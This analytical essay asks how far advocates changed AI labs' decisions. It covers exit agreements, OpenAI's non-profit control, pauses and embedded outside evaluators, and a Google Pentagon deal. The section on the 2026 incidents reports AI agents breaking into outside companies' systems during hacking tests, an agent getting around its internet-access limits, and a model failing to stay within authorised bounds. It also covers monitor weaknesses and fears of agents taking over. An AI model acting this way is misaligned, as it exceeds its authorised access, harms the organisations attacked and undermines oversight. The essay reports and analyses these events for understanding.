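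Publicity also made the clauses less useful. Former employees' silence had looked like contentment when few people knew about the clauses, but once they were widely known, it might mean only that someone had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to exploit this by asking people who were free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous. If OpenAI had kept the clauses, it would have lost the trust of its staff and gotten much less protection than before.

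Anthropic gave up even less. Employment lawyers commonly include non-disparagement and confidentiality terms in severance agreements, and a departing employee who refuses to sign usually loses only the extra payment. Nanda had received cash for signing and had no equity to lose.

The benefit to the public may have been modest too. Barnes thought other things did more to keep researchers from criticising labs, including ordinary confidentiality agreements, the wish to seem neutral, and the labs' informal power, such as being less willing to work with someone. She did not remember fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, but the threat could have mattered much more to someone whose savings were mostly OpenAI equity.

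These cases are persuasive because the companies acted quickly, but quick changes also tend to be the ones that demand little of a company. A company can change a contract in a week because it does not need to renegotiate with investors or redesign a product. A decision that demands more usually takes months, which gives competitors, lawyers and officials time to influence it. The cases with the clearest evidence are therefore likely to be the ones where the company had least to lose, and they are a poor guide to whether publicity would make a lab pause.

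### The plan to end non-profit control

According to Piper's *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, tens of billions of dollars were at stake in OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI was then a capped-profit company controlled by a non-profit, and its leaders wanted a structure that investors would find more normal. Their plan would have ended the non-profit's control of the business.

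OpenAI faced legal and public pressure for more than a year. Musk sued the company in February 2024 (Heath, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*), and OpenAI repeatedly failed to get the case thrown out. In April 2025, a group of former employees filed a brief in that lawsuit supporting non-profit control. Campaigners also published open letters urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect the charity, while OpenAI was in talks with both offices. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and in October it settled the final terms.

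In the last few weeks of this sequence, pressure and reversal came almost as close together as they did with the exit agreements, but the timing is much weaker evidence of cause here. A lawsuit, a brief, open letters and official talks were all under way, so some form of pressure was bound to come shortly before any reversal, and whichever came last would appear to have caused it.

Pressure from the attorneys general is the most likely reason for the reversal, since they could have sued to block the plan. OpenAI had little to gain from appearing to yield to officials, so its mention of talks with them is more convincing than its thanks to civic leaders, which carried no such risk. No court ordered the reversal. Musk's case was still awaiting a jury trial, which the judge later scheduled for 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI had finalized its terms.

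Musk's role is hard to classify because he had long worried about AI but also owned a competing lab. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* claims that he agreed in 2017 that OpenAI should become a for-profit, and that negotiations ended when it refused to give him full control. His lawsuit still let the former employees put their objections before a judge in a case that OpenAI could not ignore. OpenAI had released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements a year earlier, which probably made it easier for some of them to do so.

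The advocates most plausibly contributed by keeping attention on the non-profit's control of the company. The attorneys general had a duty to stop a charity from giving away its assets, and they would probably have examined the plan without any open letter. But they might have accepted a large enough payment to the charity in exchange for its power over the company. The former employees and campaigners argued that no payment could replace that power, because the charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The final terms kept the non-profit in control, which fits their argument, though the officials could have reached the same view themselves.

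The private talks that mattered were between OpenAI and officials who could sue it. The advocates addressed their brief to a judge and their letters to the attorneys general, trying to persuade people with power over Altman rather than Altman himself. This approach produced a much clearer result than Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board did.

How much OpenAI conceded is disputed. On one reading, it gave up the central part of its plan, because the OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors and halt its releases. California can also hold OpenAI to a written agreement, and OpenAI still faced a deadline under that agreement when Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. By contrast, no outside party could hold Google to its secret promise of an ethics board for DeepMind.

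On the other reading, OpenAI changed the form of the plan but kept most of its substance. The business became a public benefit corporation without the old cap on profits, and shareholders other than the Foundation own nearly three-quarters of it. The two boards share members, so one is unlikely to overrule the other, and the non-profit's board had already failed to keep Altman out after dismissing him in 2023. Keeping the non-profit in charge also helped OpenAI answer Musk, since it could tell the public that the business still had a "controlling non-profit".

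Critics remained dissatisfied after the May announcement. In June 2025 two non-profit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts. According to Nolan (2025), *The OpenAI Files* questioned OpenAI's commitment to safety and called for reforms to its leadership and accountability as it moved towards a more profit-driven model. The collection appeared too late to have caused the reversal, but it may have added to the pressure over the final terms.

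The first reading better describes the law, and the second better describes how OpenAI runs today. The final terms give the non-profit board the power to change the company's course, which even a determined board would have lacked under the original plan. To use that power, its directors would have to be willing to act against colleagues and, in most cases, against decisions they helped make on the company's own board.

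## Pauses and outside inspectors after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. By mid-September both companies had paused some training and promised to let outside inspectors work inside the company. Advocates had called for a pause since 2023, and METR had argued for well over a year that testing models just before release was not enough. The attacks helped change the companies' behaviour, which makes it harder to tell what the advocates contributed.

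### From the attacks to the promises

- 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI identifies them as the likely culprits on 20 July.
- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about slowing AI development. On the same day METR proposes how outsiders could investigate incidents like the attack.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses its models' break-ins.
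- 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training.
- 26 August: OpenAI reports on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, publish an outside investigation.
- 31 August: Anthropic announces that it has paused some of its riskier training.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for slower progress and promises outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic. Altman makes a similar promise for OpenAI.
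- Late September: OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models again, and shelves a release planned for October.
- 15 October: Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun to receive access.
- 16 November: OpenAI names four outside assessors.

The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Chief executives and chief scientists were among the first signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison lists Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now works at another AI company. Because such leaders signed it, the letter was more than staff pressing reluctant employers. It let people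 from rival companies say together that competition kept each of them from slowing down alone. By 29 July, Altman was already talking about a "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic paused only some of their work while they repaired their own safeguards. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on models it was preparing for release, and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. The open letter of 2023 had asked for a much broader halt.

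OpenAI paused training a second time after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. It is unclear when the second pause ended. By November OpenAI was arranging for outsiders to study models during training runs, so it had either started training again or expected to soon.

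On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He wanted labs to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to using outside evaluators, the only one it could take alone.

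Amodei gave the pause campaigners no credit. He wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He had a motive to say this, since his company had declined to sign the 2023 letter. But his argument is consistent with his citing a recent event as a reason for changing his mind, and it suggests the earlier campaign was unlikely to have persuaded him.

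### Kingdon's account of timing

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of how crises and proposals combine in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He studied how the US government comes to take up some ideas and not others, and described three processes that run mostly separately:

1. Problems get attention, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic.
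2. Specialists work out proposals and argue over them, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested.
3. The politics change, for example after an election or a shift in the public mood.

Occasionally the three line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. Decision-makers, such as a minister after a train crash, then want to act but have little time to design anything, so they tend to take an existing proposal that seems workable. An advocate with one ready can attach it to the problem of the moment. The crisis leads decision-makers to act at that moment, but what they do comes from the advocate's earlier work. A chief executive whose AI agents have just attacked another company is in a similar position.

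If Kingdon's account fits, it is a mistake to divide the credit between the incidents and the advocates. Suppose that a lab's probability of promising full-time outside inspectors within three months is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal ready | 1% | 10% |
| Proposal ready | 5% | 50% |

With both the incident and the proposal, the probability of the promise is 50%. Without the incident it is 45 points lower, and without the proposal it is 40 points lower. These differences add up to 85 points, more than the original 50, because most of the increase in probability required both. For each factor, the sensible question is whether the promise would have been made without it.

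This account is also easy to confirm too quickly, because advocates produce so many proposals that one will resemble almost anything a company does after an accident. Better evidence than a resemblance would be drafts dated before July, meetings between the drafts' writers and the company's decision-makers, unusual details that appear in both a draft and the company's text, or an executive who names an adviser.

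### What METR had ready

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Earlier, when labs were still proposing scaling policies, someone writing for METR had mentioned that the organisation could embed an employee in a lab to observe how it worked, which would take less of METR's labour than a full evaluation. The same writer thought the bigger obstacle was whether labs would be willing to share access and information, which a crisis can change.

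METR had tried something close to the idea by March 2026. That month it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. By mid-August METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could supply people when a lab asked.

The Decoder reported that under METR's proposal of 28 July, investigators would need to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI allowed outside investigators much less in August. It planned for two days on its premises, though it later invited them back twice. It limited them to seven questions and one week of activity, and they could not run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access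 to that model. METR's proposal might have influenced OpenAI's decision to invite outside investigators, but the terms show little sign of it.

The evidence is better for Anthropic. In his essay, Amodei links to METR's investigation when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and he gives METR as his example of a suitable evaluator. He wanted evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, which fits what METR argued in January 2025. METR had also dealt with Anthropic for years before the decision.

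After its reviews in early 2026, METR hoped that companies would give up their veto over publication and remove only confidential information. Anthropic has now given up the right to block METR's assessments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are close to what METR had asked for, and are the most specific match between its requests and Anthropic's changes. They are a real concession, because a veto would let a company that has just promised to be inspected block unfavorable findings.

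Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses nearly the same language as Amodei, but Apollo published it 17 days after his essay and may have been echoing him. Amodei also compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, a model from outside AI safety. He named METR as a candidate for the job when he set out his plan but did not credit it with the idea, whereas in 2023 he had said plainly that the Alignment Research Center first suggested scaling policies. No email, draft or minute made public so far from before 12 September shows anyone proposing full-time evaluators to him.

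### Other reasons to act

Amodei supported outside testing before the attacks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay on the need for stronger laws, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. As evidence, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had unsettled the cybersecurity industry. His existing support for outside testing explains his willingness to let outsiders in better than any pressure in July does, but it does not explain why he moved from tests of a model to a permanent team inside the company, a step that resembles METR's earlier suggestion.

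The US government had also shown that it could keep models off the market. Fortune (2026) reported that before the employees' letter, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In September a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. A company under this pressure benefits if it can tell officials that outsiders are checking its work. President Trump opposed the call to slow down, so government pressure is a much weaker explanation for that call. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

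On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent outside checks. Amodei and Altman had made their promises 17 days earlier, so the accord could have prompted those promises only if the two men had known it was coming. It may have influenced how Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the promises, since both later cited it.

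Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing. Promising slower progress is an odd way to attract investors who want growth, but it might reassure those worried about lawsuits or a ban. Agreed limits on speed would also help the leading companies stay ahead. The share sale gives Anthropic a plausible extra motive, but nothing published so far ties it to the decision.

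There is more evidence of pressure from staff. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days before the essay and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. At OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. All three were insiders, and some had the authority to make the decisions themselves.

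Altman's promise, made on the same day as Amodei's, is easier to explain. He also offered evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI could hardly offer less than its main rival just after its own agents had attacked another company. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described telling new recruits to let the companies they had turned down know which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He wrote that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence, and so pushes its rivals to race as well.

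The incidents are enough to explain the pauses and the shelved release. OpenAI had agents it could not contain and a new model that failed its internal tests, and would have had to stop and fix both even if no advocate had asked for a pause. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause only months earlier. The advocates probably had more influence on the form of the inspections. Without METR, Anthropic would still have wanted an outside check, but would have had trouble finding a group that knew its systems and could start within five weeks.

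### What the inspectors may see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish its results, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators. Only METR has the top tier of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire studies models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research described its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

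| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six researchers, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Office space, company laptops and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier runs |
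| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Apollo may explain the limits on its work | OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. A worried employee might well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

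Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of what Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating to an easier commitment. He also wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, whereas ITPro thought political pressure had. Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI was not legally bound, since the accord has no legal force, but the company was hardly acting freely. California sued it at about the time of the announcement, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Transluce had already published its terms on 13 November, so the lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the agreements, though OpenAI may have expected it.

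Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic adopted the advocates' idea without the condition that many of them thought essential. METR is a better test of the idea because it is funded by donors.

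It is too early to tell whether the inspectors will change what the companies do. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that one METR review, much like the reviews before it, questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The same post lists actions that the critic Nathan Calvin considered inconsistent with Amodei's calls for restraint, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei responded by listing costly choices, such as delaying Mythos. In his November essay, he asked for laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how far AI can speed up its own development, but he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

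For now, either company could end its programme without breaking a law. OpenAI alone decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so in early 2027 outsiders should be able to compare at least one assessor's access with what Altman promised.

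## Attempts that failed or had the opposite effect

In most of the well-known episodes, a lab did at least part of what an advocate wanted, such as promising an ethics board or adopting a scaling policy, but some failures have also become public. Google's leaders adopted none of the limits that a researcher wanted on military use of its models. Anthropic released a model that some of its supporters thought it had promised not to release. Warnings about AI also helped start two of the labs that advocates now worry about.

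### How missing failures distort the count

Suppose that advocates make 100 requests and labs grant 10 of them. Suppose also that a granted request becomes public 80% of the time and a refused one only 10% of the time. Outsiders then hear of 8 successes and 9 failures, and the apparent success rate is:

8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

The true rate is 10%. The size of the error depends on how much more likely successes are to become public than failures. In this example, they are eight times as likely.

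| How likely a success is to become public, compared with a failure | Apparent success rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 18% |
| Eight times as likely | 47% |
| Twenty times as likely | 69% |

Nobody knows how often attempts to change AI labs' decisions succeed. Labs usually announce new rules but rarely announce refusals, so successes are probably much more likely than failures to become public. Counting only public cases would therefore probably overestimate the success rate. Advocates keep some successes quiet, which makes the overestimate smaller.

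Another weakness of counting cases is that it weights them all equally. A refused request leaves a lab as it was, but a warning that inspires someone to start a new lab could do enough harm to outweigh the good from several granted requests.

### Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent the spring of 2026 trying to stop Google from giving the US Department of War (the Pentagon) broad use of its models. As an employee with no authority over the contract, he was in much the same position as an outside advocate, except that he could message executives directly. Most of what follows comes from his own account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

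After federal officers shot and killed two people in January, Turner's first aim was to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies. He expected a petition to fail, because Google had already ignored a large one. He reasoned that Google could replace 100 ordinary engineers but not a few stars, so he decided to approach Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch.

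In late February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Turner wanted Google to refuse such terms too. He collected about 250 signatures on an internal petition asking Dean to stop any deal that included them, and he persuaded Dean to sign a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

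The brief is the only part of the campaign that had a visible effect. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that the Google signatures had added to some officials' fear that the company would back out of a deal. He had recruited Dean and nearly half of the other Google signatories, so he probably made the Pentagon more hesitant for a few weeks.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have specific terms to take to Pichai. It would require appropriate human control over each use of force and bar the government from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose any overrulings in a yearly report to the company's AI employees. Turner also included some minor provisions he was prepared to give up in negotiation.

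At the lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private. Two weeks later he sent the proposal to Hassabis. He had some reason for hope. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the 2014 sale barred military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months.

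Google signed the Pentagon deal on 27 April, the same day that more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Senior managers had repeatedly told Turner that this would not happen. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports the same account from a DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner. Google did not announce the deal to its staff, who learned of it from the news.

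Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Decoder (*Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*) that "should not" has no legal weight. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it had kept control of its own. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might weaken its protections too.

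Google defends the agreement as responsible support for national security. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg Google was providing access to its commercial models, not doing custom work. The company also said it remained committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reports that Google stressed it was one of many suppliers in a "broad consortium". In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis argued that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, so Google needed to work with governments.

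That is a good argument for selling AI to the Pentagon, but a weaker one for accepting limits that Google cannot enforce. Google could answer that the Pentagon would have rejected anything stricter. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but thinks Google should then have turned down the deal.

Google also said it had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a Business Insider report. Hassabis's reply fits that description, but the senior policy staff's failure to respond contradicts it. Google's ethics review did sometimes stop military work. On 11 February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest after such a review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner had not yet begun to campaign about military contracts, so his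 campaign did not cause the withdrawal.

Staff had succeeded in 2018, when protests and resignations led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff had less power eight years later. Layoffs had made them easier to ignore, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. The Pentagon had also just punished Anthropic for refusing, so Turner was asking Google to risk punishment as well as the loss of a contract.

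Turner's plan depended on Dean threatening to resign. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner thought the pledge required him to leave if Google signed the contract. Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, because the contract has no binding limits. This is plausible, but Dean might have made the threat and Pichai might have judged that losing him would hurt Google less than angering the government. Dean left in August to found a start-up, after Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

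Turner got little help from outside. At a conference in Paris in February, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, said his association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. By Turner's account, the association never held the poll or made a statement. Its interim director said at different points that it needed more time, that it was unsure which principle to cite, and that Anthropic had already spoken for itself. Turner then asked for a private introduction to decision-makers at Google, a much smaller step for the association than a public statement, and got no reply.

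He avoided the press during the campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to change Google from the inside. He left on 9 June and published his account in July. Outsiders already knew about the petition to Dean from the New York Times, but if he had stayed, they probably would not have learned about the lunch, the proposal or the message to Hassabis. Other employees left later. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had called the deal shameful, also resigned, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

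### What Anthropic's supporters thought it had promised

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that the largest model, Opus, beat its peers on most of the common tests. Some people had supported the company because they believed it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and the release surprised them.

Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first round, understood from Dario Amodei that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei. Others in the AI safety community had heard of such a commitment second-hand.

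Anthropic employees disagreed about how widely people had believed this. One who joined in 2023, and who knew the community before the company existed, had basically never heard of such a commitment until the dispute. Another reportedly said the belief was widespread in 2022. Both may be right if the assurance circulated in Anthropic's early years and was little discussed afterwards.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the claim formally. The closest to an answer came from Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft its scaling policy. Participants in the dispute took him to be arguing that the policy openly allowed Anthropic to advance the frontier, provided its safeguards kept pace. This is a fair reading of the policy, but it does not establish what Amodei had told people earlier. Critics replied that if Amodei had given the assurance, the policy had quietly contradicted it.

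Some defenders thought Anthropic had kept its word, because Opus was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was then a year old. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued instead that people worried mainly about future superintelligence should welcome the release. A commenter objected that the post missed the main complaint, which was about honesty.

The wording Moskovitz remembered might allow the launch of a slightly better model, and it would allow a lab to build a much better one without launching it. The distinction between building and launching matters because other investors had reportedly heard that Amodei hoped for a lead competitors could never close. One critic concluded that Amodei must have lied to somebody. Branwen saw no direct contradiction, since Anthropic could be far ahead in private without offering its best model to the public. If so, Amodei would not have lied, but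 such an assurance would do little to slow a race, because competing labs could still hurry to build models for their own use.

Two people's similar accounts of what Amodei told them are reasonable evidence that he said something of the sort, but weaker evidence that he made a promise. He may have described what Anthropic planned to do at the time, and a listener who hoped for restraint may have remembered the plan as a commitment. Anthropic did hold back its chatbot early on, as Tallinn has said, so the plan was probably sincere. But Amodei also had a motive to reassure wealthy supporters and possible recruits, and he could do so without putting anything in writing.

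When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, critics could compare the old and new policies line by line. Moskovitz and the others had only their memories of conversations, so they could not show that Anthropic had broken its word or make it keep the assurance. One commenter thought it had never been plausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would hold itself back for long. Anthropic has since released more models that it says are at the frontier.

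### Warnings that helped to start labs

Yudkowsky's institute ran the 2010 Singularity Summit, where Hassabis hoped to meet Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Shane Legg to Thiel that year, and Thiel later invested in DeepMind.

In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He co-founded OpenAI the following year, a few months after hearing DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting. Musk was worried about AI before he read the book, and had already invested in DeepMind to keep watch on it, but the book may have influenced his response. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which gave readers who agreed with him and distrusted Google a reason to want a second laboratory.

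Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field, helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so his remark deserves some weight. But he was also teasing a prominent critic of his company, and in his 2015 proposal to Musk he had given rivalry with Google as the reason.

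The case that advocacy sped up the race goes as follows:

1. To warn people about AGI, advocates had to convince them that it was possible and would be extraordinarily powerful. An ambitious founder can take the same claims as a reason to build it.
2. Advocates put founders in touch with rich people who took AGI seriously, at a time when very few investors did.
3. Each new lab gave worried people a reason to start another. Google's purchase of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic.
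4. More labs make for a closer race, which leaves each of them less time for safety.

The usual reply is that these founders would have acted anyway. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI, and Yudkowsky may only have helped them reach Thiel sooner. Google, Facebook and others were also hiring AI researchers for commercial reasons unrelated to Bostrom.

This reply is more convincing for AI research in general than for the race between labs. ChatGPT alarmed Google enough that it merged its two main AI laboratories. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have moved more slowly, at least for a few years. For DeepMind, the introduction mattered most if no other investor would have backed an AGI company with no products in 2010, and there can't have been many who would.

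Defenders of the advocates also argue that without them, lab leaders would have cared less about safety. There is some evidence for this, since DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board, OpenAI held back GPT-2, and Anthropic wrote a scaling policy. Founders who had never thought about the danger probably would not have done any of these things. But the ethics board lapsed and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the founders' concern has protected the public less than those first decisions suggested. Even Tallinn doubts his power over the labs he funded.

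Whether the advocates did more good than harm depends largely on how much more careful they made the labs. Suppose that without them there would have been two labs, each with an independent 20% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The probability that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.8² = 36%

Now suppose advocacy adds a third lab but makes all three more careful. If each lab's chance falls to 10%, the total risk falls to 27%. If it falls only to 15%, the total rises to about 39%, and the advocates have made things worse. These numbers are invented, and they leave out speed. If the extra lab also brings AGI forward by several years, researchers have less time to work out which safeguards are adequate, and even careful labs are more likely to get them wrong.
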